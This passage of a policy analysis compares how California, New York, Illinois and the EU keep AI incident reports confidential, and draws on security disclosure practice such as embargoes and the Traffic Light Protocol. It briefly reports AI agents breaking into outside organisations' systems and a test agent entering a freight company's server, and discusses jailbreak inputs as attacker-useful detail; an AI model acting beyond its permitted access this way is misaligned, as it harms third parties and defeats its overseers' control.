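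New York gives its office in the Department of Financial Services the most freedom in sharing reports. According to IRMI, an insurance industry publisher that sets out the RAISE Act's provisions almost word for word, the office can share reports with "other governmental entities", a phrase wide enough to include a city or another state's regulator. The office should consider factors such as the incident's severity and whether the danger continues, and it must consider sending the report to the state attorney general. It may, but doesn't have to, consider trade secrets and the other risks.

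New York also guarantees that a forwarded report stays exempt from the state's public-records law. In California, a copy that Cal OES sends to another state agency probably stays exempt too, because it is still a report that a developer submitted to Cal OES. It is less clear whether a copy sent to the Legislature stays exempt, because the Legislature answers records requests under a separate law that SB 53's exemption doesn't mention. Neither state can control whether a federal agency releases its copy, because the federal Freedom of Information Act applies there.

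The New York office could also make public some of what is now secret. It can make rules that add reporting or publication requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). For example, it might require developers to publish a short account of each incident's cause once they have fixed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that Cal OES has no comparable power.

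Illinois keeps more kinds of documents confidential than California or New York because its law requires more kinds. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they follow the act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

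The Illinois General Assembly exempted the unredacted audit report and the auditor's notes and work papers from public disclosure when the state's emergency management agency or attorney general holds them. But the act requires developers to send only the redacted report, and even when officials ask for access, developers may show them a redacted version. The state may therefore rarely see the unredacted report that the exemption protects.

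### Documents that developers publish themselves

SB 53 is more precise about the documents that companies must publish. Large frontier developers must post a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer must post a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.

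The developer must then describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the original text for five years. For example, a reader might see a blacked-out paragraph with a note that it describes how the company monitors access to its model weights and that publishing it would help an intruder. The reader wouldn't learn the method but could ask whether the explanation is plausible and whether the company has hidden an unusual amount.

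New York and Illinois have the same rule. Its weakness is that companies make their own redactions and no official has to approve them. In Illinois, the auditor will at least see the originals. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement before passing the bill. SB 53 doesn't provide for routine checks of redactions, but companies must keep the original text for five years, so it will still exist if the attorney general investigates in that time.

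A similar rule could work for incident reports. In the stolen-model case, the company could file a full report and a public version at the same time. The public version might give the date of the theft and the number of people injured, and explain that the company left out the model's name because it had not yet released the model. Cal OES would not have to draft anything, but it would need someone able to challenge excessive redactions. Legislators wrote such a rule for published documents in the section just before the one on incident reports, but chose a blanket exemption for the reports.

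### When a federal report replaces the state one

All three laws allow for a possible federal reporting system. In California, Cal OES may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's rules. The federal standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Once a developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to follow the federal standard, meeting that standard counts as meeting the state's, and failing to meet it violates California law.

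The federal standard doesn't have to require any report to California. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* therefore interprets the clause to mean that a developer on this route need not report to Cal OES. The state would then hear about an incident only if a federal agency, the developer or a journalist told it. The attorney general could still seek a penalty from a large developer that failed to report to the federal government, but might have no way of learning of the failure. The state would still receive internal-use summaries, because a different section requires them.

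New York avoided this problem by requiring a developer on its federal route to send the state office a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to federal authorities. Illinois doesn't require copies, but it has stricter requirements for the federal system, which must also require independent audits equivalent to the state's.

The change would also put the original report under a different records law, the federal Freedom of Information Act. That law exempts classified information, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but it generally requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Unless Congress created a special exemption, a requester might get a partly blacked-out incident report from a federal agency when California would have withheld the whole document. But a defence or intelligence agency might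 classify the report, and then even California's Governor might not be able to see it.

None of the three states appears to have designated a federal standard by early December 2026, and Cal OES's reporting page doesn't name one. The states had little to designate. In October, the White House's AI task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer. Federal agencies published voluntary incident practices the next day. Those practices might still qualify, since SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a guidance document, but their reporting standards would have to match the state's.

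Federal action could also keep some incident reports from reaching California without any decision by Cal OES. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a defence contract prohibited a developer from telling anyone outside the federal government about an incident, the developer could argue that it didn't have to report that incident to the state.

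### Whether a secret report is any use

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI object to how little the states can do with the reports they collect. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), they argue that information is only as valuable as the actions it leads to. Most of the effort goes into investigating an incident and writing the report, and society gets little benefit from that effort if the report then stays in a state agency with limited authority. They want states to share reports with governors, legislatures and, above all, the federal government, which has more expertise and authority on national security.

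Their criticism is strongest for internal-use summaries. Companies sometimes run unreleased models with fewer safeguards, so a summary could contain the first sign of a dangerous new ability. The sharing clauses in California and Illinois cover incident reports but not these summaries. If a summary described a model that could carry out cyberattacks by itself, New York's office would have express power to send the summary to the federal specialists best able to judge the danger, but Cal OES would not.

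The objection is weaker for incident reports, because all three states can already send them to the federal government. But they don't have to, and they have little guidance on when they should. According to the Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues, how to triage information about AI incidents is one of the early choices that will shape California's system for years. A default could help, such as requiring Cal OES to forward every report to a named federal office within a week unless it records a reason not to.

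Arnold and Llerena themselves provide one argument for confidentiality. A company that has to report only when it assesses risk has a reason to do fewer or less thorough assessments. SB 53 creates this incentive because it requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal-use risk without setting a minimum standard for how developers assess it. A promise that few people will read the summary gives the company less reason to avoid a candid assessment. Arnold and Llerena would rather set minimum requirements, so that companies can't avoid reporting by not assessing risks. They also accept that companies need clear assurances of confidentiality, and their case for sharing within government depends on recipients keeping the information private.

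Regulators can therefore share reports more widely and still keep them from the public, as New York's rule on forwarded copies shows. However, each additional copy is another that someone could leak or steal. That risk is small for a four-item incident report, which contains little worth stealing. It is larger for an internal-use summary that describes a model's dangerous abilities, although federal specialists would need to see that document most.

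Arnold and Llerena go further and argue that governments should, where appropriate, share information with vulnerable companies and the public. None of the three laws provides for sending incident reports to either. In California, an official who wanted to warn other developers would have to rely on the cybersecurity centre's general duty to issue warnings, or release the report and risk losing the exemption.

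SB 53's confidentiality rules do not appear to have changed in 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights two new AI auditing laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, but no amendment to SB 53. In November, a state report written in consultation with Cal OES recommended expanding incident reporting and letting the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. The recommendations listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) don't include public access to incident reports. AB 1, introduced on December 7, would revise and rename SB 53, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). It would lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, so Cal OES could receive reports about more models.

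## How EU law keeps reports confidential

California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, but the EU's AI Act has no such exemption. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential. However, the Commission and national authorities decide requests from the public under separate laws on access to documents, so they may still have to release part of an incident report when a journalist asks for it.

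### What Article 78 requires of officials

Article 78 binds the Commission, which includes the AI Office, and the national market surveillance authorities. It also binds the "notified bodies" that assess some high-risk products before they go on sale, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, such as an outside expert the AI Office hires to study an incident. It probably doesn't stop the company that filed a report, or the people its model harmed, from publishing what they know.

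The first paragraph of the EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires officials to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work, in a way that protects five interests in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
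- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

The protection for trade secrets has exceptions, which the Act borrows from the Trade Secrets Directive and which cover cases such as whistleblowing.

In the stolen-model case, where an outsider used a contractor's login to copy a developer's weights, this list would cover most of the final EU report. The route through the backup server is a security matter, and the network logs may reveal how the company stores its models. Disclosing the date of the theft would less clearly harm a listed interest. Article 78 doesn't make every line of a report secret, but an official who is unsure about a line will probably withhold it.

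Recital 167, part of the Act's introductory text, gives the purpose of confidentiality as "trustful and constructive cooperation" among EU and national authorities. Regulators will share files more readily if they trust their counterparts in other countries not to leak them. Companies may also write more openly when they expect secrecy, but the recital does not give this as a purpose.

Under the second paragraph, authorities may request only data strictly necessary to assess a system's risk or to exercise their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity, which partly addresses the concern that stored incident reports would be a target for theft. They must also delete the data once it is no longer needed for the purpose for which they obtained it.

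The deletion rule could make it harder to learn from past incidents. An incident that looks isolated in 2027 may turn out in 2030 to be the first of a series, and by then the authority may have deleted the report. A company that follows the Code of Practice keeps its own records for at least five years, so the authority could ask for them again, but only if someone at the authority remembered the incident.

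The third paragraph of Article 78 gives extra protection to information about systems used by police, border, immigration and asylum authorities. Suppose a police force's facial recognition system picks out the wrong man because of his ethnicity, and officers hold him overnight. The national regulator may tell the Commission about this in confidence, but may not pass on sensitive operational data, such as details of the investigation that led officers to use the system. If releasing the information would jeopardise public and national security, the Commission must first consult the regulator that supplied it and the police force, but Article 78 gives neither a veto. If the police built the system themselves, its technical documentation stays on their premises, and only regulatory staff with the right security clearance may see or copy it.

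Under the fourth paragraph, authorities keep their rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings despite these confidentiality rules. After the theft of the model, for example, the AI Office could tell other developers to check whether their limits on outgoing data cover their backup servers.

Under the fifth paragraph, the Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if they have a confidentiality arrangement with them that guarantees adequate protection. This could matter a good deal because many of the largest developers are American. The AI Office would need an arrangement covering Cal OES before sending it a report about a Californian company. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models but doesn't regulate companies, so it may not count as a regulator.

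### When the duty began, and how it covers AI models

The confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the EU AI Act have applied since August 2, 2025. The Act's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* lists the article among the exceptions to the general start date of August 2, 2026, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* confirms the earlier date. Reference sites disagree about the date, and one online edition of the Act prints the general start date above Article 78. Providers of systemic-risk models also had to start reporting serious incidents on August 2, 2025, so the confidentiality rules have covered their reports from the beginning.

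Parts of Article 78 refer only to AI systems, whereas the most sensitive reports concern models. The EU AI Act's *Article 55*, which contains the reporting duty for systemic-risk models, addresses this in its third paragraph by requiring officials to treat any information or documentation they obtain under the article, "including trade secrets", in line with Article 78.

A company may also report something that Article 55 doesn't cover, and commentators already disagree about how far the reporting duty extends. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes an OpenAI report that the Act may not have required.

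Article 78 should protect such a report anyway, because it covers whatever officials obtain in their work. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds that Article 78 applies to information companies send the AI Office under that chapter. A company that reports more than it has to therefore has a stronger claim to confidentiality in the EU than in California, where the exemption covers only reports of a defined type of incident.

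Companies that follow the Code can hold back very little from the AI Office. They may redact an incident report only as far as other EU law requires, for instance to protect a victim's personal data. They must give the AI Office access to their unredacted safety frameworks within five business days of confirming them. The Code doesn't treat trade secrecy as a reason for a company to leave out a passage, though the AI Office has reason to keep such a passage confidential.

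### Which officials see a report

A report's route depends on whether it concerns a model or a system and, for high-risk systems, on who supervises the system.

| What the incident involved | First recipient | Who hears next |
|---|---|---|
| A systemic-risk model | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | No fixed list |
| A high-risk system under the AI Office's supervision | The AI Office | The authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is located |
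| Most other high-risk systems | The authority in the country where the incident occurred | The Commission |

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, national authorities must notify the Commission of a serious incident immediately, whether or not they have acted on it. If the incident breached fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights. If a hiring tool rejected applicants because of their ethnicity, for example, the authority could have to inform the country's equality body. That body may then request any documents it needs for its work, and the authority must provide them, obtaining them from the company if necessary. Articles 73 and 77 do not give the rejected applicants a right to request and receive these documents.

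The second row of the table comes from an amendment that the EU published on July 24, 2026 as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under the final legislative text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office now has sole charge of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The exceptions in the first group are AI in certain regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and some systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

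Suppose a company sells a recruitment tool based on its own model, has its EU representative in Ireland, and discovers that the tool has been unlawfully rejecting Portuguese applicants. Under the original rule, the company would have reported to Portugal's market surveillance authority. It must now report to the AI Office, which must promptly send the relevant information to the Irish authority. The amendment doesn't expressly require anyone to tell the Portuguese authority. The rule on informing rights bodies still applies, so Portugal's equality body should presumably hear about the case.

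The change also affects who decides whether the public may see the report. A journalist in Lisbon would now request it from the Commission under EU law, instead of from a Portuguese authority under Portuguese law. In practice this won't matter until at least December 2027, when the first high-risk rules apply. Reports about systemic-risk models already went to the AI Office, and the amendment doesn't change that.

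The amendment also bars the AI Office from using information it collects through its new investigative powers over AI systems for anything other than the purposes of the AI Act. For example, the Office could use a seized document to fine a company under the Act, but not in a competition case. On a literal reading, this rule doesn't cover incident reports, because companies file them under a different article. It doesn't cover investigations of general-purpose models either.

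### When a member of the public asks for a report

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer a request. If it refuses, the requester can ask it to reconsider, and can then complain to the European Ombudsman or sue in the EU's General Court.

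If a journalist asked for the final report on the stolen model, the Commission would normally ask the company for its views, though the company could not veto the release. Officials would then check the report against the exceptions in Article 4 of the regulation. Three matter most here:

- **Public security.** The Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security, however strong the public interest in the information.
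- **Commercial interests, including intellectual property.** The Commission must refuse if release would undermine them, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure.
- **Inspections, investigations and audits.** The Commission must refuse if release would undermine their purpose, with the same allowance for an overriding public interest.

The harm from disclosure must be reasonably foreseeable, and if an exception covers only some passages, the Commission must release the rest. The journalist might therefore receive the date of the theft and an account of the harm it caused, with the route through the backup server blacked out. The unread alarm would be more disputed, because the company could say that the news would drive customers away, and the journalist could reply that embarrassment is not a commercial interest. Exceptions last only as long as the content justifies them,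 generally for no more than 30 years, although protection for commercial interests can last longer.

Requesters seldom win by arguing that there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, because they have to show why it applies to the particular document, and the EU courts don't accept a general appeal to transparency. The closest precedent on AI is Breyer v REA, which concerned an EU-funded project to test an automated lie detector on travellers at the border. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, asked for the project's documents. In 2021 the General Court held that the agency in charge should have released the passages that the commercial exception did not cover. It rejected his argument that the need for public debate outweighed the companies' interest in keeping the rest confidential, partly because the project had to share its results with the public anyway. He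 appealed and lost in 2023.

That reasoning would carry less weight for an incident report, since the AI Act doesn't require a company to publish the results of its investigation. The harm would also have happened already, whereas the lie detector was still a research project. A journalist might have an even stronger case for disclosure if an AI system at a chemical plant had released toxic gas, because a separate EU regulation on environmental information presumes an overriding public interest in information about emissions, except in certain investigations.

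### Whether the Commission could refuse without reading the report

For some files, the EU courts let the Commission presume that release would cause harm without examining each document. The Court of Justice accepted this for state aid investigations in Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau (2010) and for cartel files in EnBW (2014). One reason was that these fields have their own rules on who may see the file, and public requests would let people bypass them. The requester can still try to show that the presumption doesn't apply to a document or that a public interest in release overrides it. If that fails, the Commission doesn't have to release even the harmless passages, so a presumption can have much the same effect as California's blanket exemption.

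Nobody knows yet whether a presumption of confidentiality would cover AI incident reports. PTC Therapeutics v EMA (2020) suggests that it need not. A drug company wanted the EU's medicines agency to treat an entire clinical trial report as confidential. The Court of Justice held that the agency did not have to apply a presumption and could examine the report's contents. It also expected the company to explain how releasing particular passages would harm it. A routinely filed incident report seems closer to that trial report than to a cartel file.

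The answer might change once the AI Office opened an investigation and added the report to its file. The 2026 amendment sets out when a company under investigation may see the AI Office's file, and it protects other companies' business secrets. The Commission could argue that these rules justify a presumption, as similar rules do in cartel cases. But the rules apply to the AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75, so the argument is weaker for a report about a general-purpose model.

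No EU court appears to have ruled on access to an AI incident report. The first reporting duty is little more than a year old, and a lawsuit over access can easily take longer than that. Someone may have requested a report from the Commission without publicising the request.

When a national authority holds the report, national law applies, and the results may differ. Germany's federal freedom-of-information law protects trade secrets unless the company consents to their release, without weighing them against the public interest. Sweden's constitution gives people a right to see official documents, and authorities need a specific ground to keep one secret. If the Commission holds a document that came from a national authority, that country can ask the Commission not to release it without the country's agreement. The Court of Justice has held that the country must base any objection on the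 regulation's own exceptions.

### What anyone can see without asking

The AI Act does not require the AI Office or national authorities to publish incident reports, summaries of them or even a yearly count. The public has to rely on documents that serve other purposes.

Companies that follow the Code publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of the reports they write on each model's risks, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary of a model report if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. The Code doesn't require them to publish summaries of incident reports. A serious incident may force a company to reassess its framework, so readers who compare two versions of the framework summary might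 notice a new safeguard. They couldn't reliably tell whether an incident prompted the change, or which incident it was.

Warnings and recalls inform the public more directly. Under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, authorities can require a company to recall a dangerous product and alert the public. They must also publish information that they consider relevant to protecting users. The 2026 amendment applies this rule to the AI Office for the systems it supervises. The rule is the closest EU law comes to a duty to publish incidents, but it depends on the authority's judgement and doesn't require the release of any report. For general-purpose models, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the AI Act doesn't require it to tell the public what went wrong. Once the high-risk rules apply, an EU database will also show whether many of the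 systems registered in it are still on the market or have been recalled.

The public may learn more if an incident leads to enforcement. When the AI Office accepts a company's commitments or finds a breach in a case involving a system it supervises, it must publish the company's name, the main content of the decision and any penalty. Read literally, the duty also covers decisions to close a case without finding a breach. It doesn't cover the decision to open an investigation, so a case could run for years before anything was published. Article 101, on fines for providers of general-purpose models, contains no similar duty to publish.

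Officials also disclose some information to the press. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Commission evidently doesn't regard the absence of a report as confidential, which makes it harder to argue that a report's existence must be confidential.

In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on security, external evaluation and model monitoring. It sent them after the companies' agents had broken into outside organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises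 Euronews reporting. The public therefore knows which subjects the AI Office asked about, but not what the companies had already told it.

The following month, the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents commercial and non-commercial interests, on technological developments, including incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Briefings like this could let a wider group learn from incidents without seeing the reports.

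A person requesting an incident report has a better legal position in the EU than in the three US states. California can withhold a whole report because it is an incident report, while the Commission must normally find a specific harm, release whatever is harmless and weigh most of its objections against the public interest. That advantage would largely disappear if the courts allowed a presumption of confidentiality. EU reports also contain far more technical detail than the states' short statements, so more of each report may qualify for protection. The states do slightly better on routine publication, since California at least requires a yearly anonymised summary. To find out how many serious incidents were reported to the AI Office in 2026, a European would have to request a document containing the number, and the Commission might not have one.

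## Reports that could help attackers, and how security researchers disclose flaws

California legislators exempted incident reports from public-records requests, arguing that details in the reports might endanger people. The EU's AI Act also protects public security. The danger from disclosure is real for some parts of a report and negligible for others. Software security researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades, because they have to tell people enough about a flaw to get it fixed without helping anyone exploit it. Most keep the technical details secret for weeks or months and then publish them.

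### What an attacker could use

The detail most directly useful to an attacker would be an input that worked, such as the exact text that got a model past its safeguards, because a reader can try it without understanding why it succeeded. A report may also identify an unpatched flaw, which remains in every copy of the software until users install a fix. A description of a company's defences can stay useful for longer, since a company may repair one flaw in a day but need months to change how it monitors its network. The unprotected backup server in the stolen-model case is an example.

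The date of an incident, the harm it did and its broad cause rarely help an attacker. Attackers already know that stolen passwords work, so they learn nothing from "an outsider used a contractor's login". The victim's name is usually harmless too, but naming the freight company whose server the test agent entered would give attackers a target if the company were still running the unpatched software. Once it had installed the fix, security would no longer be a reason to withhold the name.

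By this measure, the states' short reports need not contain much dangerous information, because a developer can complete one without identifying a flaw or quoting an input. The root cause analysis under the EU's Code of Practice is more sensitive.

The danger also depends on how much work the attacker still has to do. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, argues that its published reports typically describe only one of several flaws that a real attack would need, and that anyone able to supply the rest could usually have built a similar attack without the report. That argument is much weaker for an input that gets past a model's safeguards, because the input may work without any changes.

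### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, step by step

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline. In the freight case, the AI developer would be the finder, and the maker would be the company that wrote the server software. The process would normally have five steps:

1. The finder sends the maker a private technical description of the flaw. A finder who needs help can go to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts the maker.
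2. The maker confirms that the flaw exists and works out which versions have it. CERT/CC also tries to verify the reports it receives, and CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* lists low severity and lack of time among its reasons for declining a valid one.
3. The maker writes and tests a fix, or at least a workaround.
4. Everyone who knows about the flaw observes an embargo, an agreed period in which they do not publish it.
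5. The maker releases the fix, and the finder or CERT/CC publishes an account of the flaw. It usually gets a number in CVE, a public catalogue that lets security staff everywhere check whether they have the same problem.

The embargo has a deadline so that the maker can't extend it indefinitely by failing to produce a fix. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and Project Zero's rules set different ones:

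| | CERT/CC | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days after the initial report, fix or no fix | 90 days after the report to the maker, fix or no fix |
| The maker releases a fix early | Schedule open to negotiation | Details follow 30 days after the fix |
| A fix is nearly ready at the deadline | Schedule open to negotiation | Up to 14 more days |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | Probably sooner than 45 days | 7-day deadline |
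| The fix means changing a standard or the core of an operating system | Later than 45 days | Same deadline, with rare exceptions |

CERT/CC adopted the 45-day rule in October 2000, but Government Technology reported that CERT/CC continued to withhold exploits. It publishes unfixed flaws because researchers who see no responsible way to get a flaw published often release it themselves to force the maker to act. If the maker disputes the finding, CERT/CC also posts the maker's statement.

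For more than a decade, Google's researchers let makers decide when to publish. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Under its deadline policy, Google Project Zero had handled 2,131 flaws by July 2025, and only 95 became public before users had a fix. One maker responded 40% faster over seven years. These are Google's own figures, and the industry's habits changed in other ways over the same period, so the deadline may not explain all of the improvement. But the figures suggest that a firm deadline rarely leaves users exposed. Google extended its deadlines in only ten cases. The longest by far was the 216 days it allowed for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in computer processors.

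Keeping a flaw secret long after it is fixed would achieve little. Attackers compare the software before and after an update and quickly work out what the maker repaired, even without a published explanation. Most defenders lack the resources for that analysis, so continued secrecy would mainly keep them from learning about the flaw.

### Announcing a flaw without describing it

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also told the public about unfixed flaws, as a trial. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the maker, the product, the report date and the 90-day deadline, but it gives no technical details until the deadline (Willis, 2025). For example, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) lists a flaw in Samsung Mobile's image codecs, reported on November 20, 2025, with a deadline of February 19, 2026.

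The early notice is meant to help companies that build on someone else's product. When a chip maker fixes a driver, the phone companies that use it must still add the fix to their own updates, and phone owners are unprotected until then. An early notice lets phone companies ask the chip maker about the flaw. Willis accepts that the notice may bring unwelcome attention to makers whose products nobody else builds on, but denies that it helps attackers, because everyone already assumes that complex software has flaws. Security expert Bruce Schneier had mixed feelings about the change (*Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier on Security, 2025).

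An agency such as Cal OES could treat AI incidents the same way by announcing that it had received a report about a named developer on a certain date. An attacker would learn even less from this than from Project Zero's list, which identifies the product.

Security organisations disagree about whom to tell privately about a flaw before publishing it. CERT/CC generally informs anyone it trusts who can contribute to the solution, which can include makers whose products don't have the flaw and operators of critical infrastructure at risk. Google Project Zero by default tells only the maker. It has found that wider sharing under embargo leads to leaks and slower fixes, and that nobody applies consistent criteria for whom to include. Both approaches are relevant to the proposal that states should pass incident reports to other developers. CERT/CC's practice shows that such sharing can be routine,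 but Project Zero's experience suggests that the list of recipients should be short and the embargo brief.

### When the law requires disclosure

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices sold in the EU, to report any product flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. Makers must also report severe security incidents, with the same first two deadlines and a final report due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

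The notices go through a single online platform to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team must normally forward them without delay to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available. In exceptional circumstances, it may wait on justified cybersecurity grounds, for instance while a coordinated disclosure is under way, but only for as long as strictly necessary. It must tell ENISA why it is waiting and when it expects to forward the notice.

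In a few cases, ENISA itself initially receives only general information about the product and the exploit. This requires the maker to indicate, for example, that attackers have exploited the flaw in only one member state, or that passing on the details would create an imminent high risk. The maker must still tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

More than fifty security experts objected to an earlier draft in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that 24-hour reporting would give dozens of government agencies a constantly updated list of unfixed flaws. Criminals and foreign spies would want to steal the list, and governments might be tempted to use it for their own intelligence and surveillance. The experts asked for an explicit ban on such uses and for the deadline to start only once a fix was available. Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline.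 The power to delay onward notice reduces how many agencies hold a report, but it doesn't prevent the first agency to receive the report from misusing it.

For AI incident reports, this objection applies mainly to the EU's AI Office, which may hold root cause analyses for models that are still in use. The objection is a reason to ask for fewer dangerous details and to delete them early.

A 2023 rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, takes almost the opposite approach, requiring prompt public notice of cyber incidents without the technical detail. A listed company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material, which broadly means important to a reasonable investor. If it is, the company has four business days from that decision to publish the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. It may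 leave out details of its systems, weaknesses and planned response if publishing them would hinder fixing the problem.

The rule also limits how long the government can delay publication. If the US attorney general finds that publication poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety, the company can wait up to 30 days. Extensions can bring the total to 120 days, and the SEC would have to agree to any further delay.

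If the developer in the stolen-model case were a listed company and judged the theft material, investors would learn within days of that decision when the theft happened, roughly what the thief took and what it might cost the company. If the later attack triggered a state report, Cal OES could still refuse to release the date of the theft, even though the company had already announced it to investors. The SEC's rule has its own weakness, because the company judges what is material and the four days start only when it has decided. But the rule shows that a regulator can require a useful public account of a security incident without helping the next attacker.

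### Sharing with a limited group

Security teams also need a way to warn each other without warning everyone. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The sender of a message chooses the label:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individual recipients |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
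| Amber | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| Clear | Anyone |

The labels depend on trust and have no legal force of their own. FIRST specifies that they aren't intended to affect freedom-of-information laws, so an agency that marked a report red could still have to release it if no exemption applied. Their advantage is that different parts of a report can carry different labels. In the freight case, the developer could send the agent's commands to the software's maker under red, describe the cause to other developers under green, and mark the date and the damage clear.

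Industry groups use such labels to exchange warnings. American banks, hospitals and electricity companies, among others, have information sharing and analysis centres, where a member that has been attacked can alert the rest. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a similar centre for AI.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Under the agreement, one company could warn its rivals within hours. But developers outside the Forum have no right to these warnings, and because the exchanges are private, outsiders can't tell how much the members share.

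In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. They found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when a competitor's model might have the same flaw. The survey could easily have missed confidential exchanges, but a researcher who reports a flaw to one developer has no assurance that anyone else will hear about it.

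### How AI flaws differ from software flaws

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the maker can eventually remove the flaw, but AI developers often can't. Even if they train the model to refuse a known harmful input or add a filter that blocks it, a slightly different wording may still work. An embargo that lasted until the flaw was completely fixed could therefore never end.

CERT/CC's deadline for disclosing software flaws doesn't depend on a fix, and *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* includes a step for mitigating flaws that a maker cannot fix. An AI developer could likewise get a set period to put filters and monitoring in place, after which it would publish the kind of failure and the harm. The exact input that caused the failure might have to stay secret for longer, because the filters might not stop a close variant.

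Some inputs also work on the models of several competing companies. The finder then has to notify all of them, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If the finder tells only one company, the other companies' users remain exposed. A flaw in a software component that many products contain creates a similar problem, but the finder can usually list the products that use it. Nobody can be sure which AI models share a weakness without testing them, and testing requires giving more people the input.

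When a model's weights can be downloaded, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it, and people who want the old behaviour can keep their copies indefinitely. If the flaw were kept secret until every copy was replaced, it might never be disclosed. But a hospital that runs its own copy has to protect its patients itself, and it can't add a filter against a danger it doesn't know about.

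It may also be unclear who is responsible. Pustozerova and colleagues describe failures in AI agents that arise only when components interact, even though each component works as its maker intended. In the freight case, the model's developer, the maker of a software tool the agent used and the operator of the test environment might each say the fault lay elsewhere. The server software at least has a known maker. If nobody accepts responsibility for the agent's behaviour, nobody confirms the report or starts work on a fix.

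These differences justify keeping some technical passages secret for longer, but the risk that one flaw affects many models is also a reason to tell more people about it, at least in general terms.

### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

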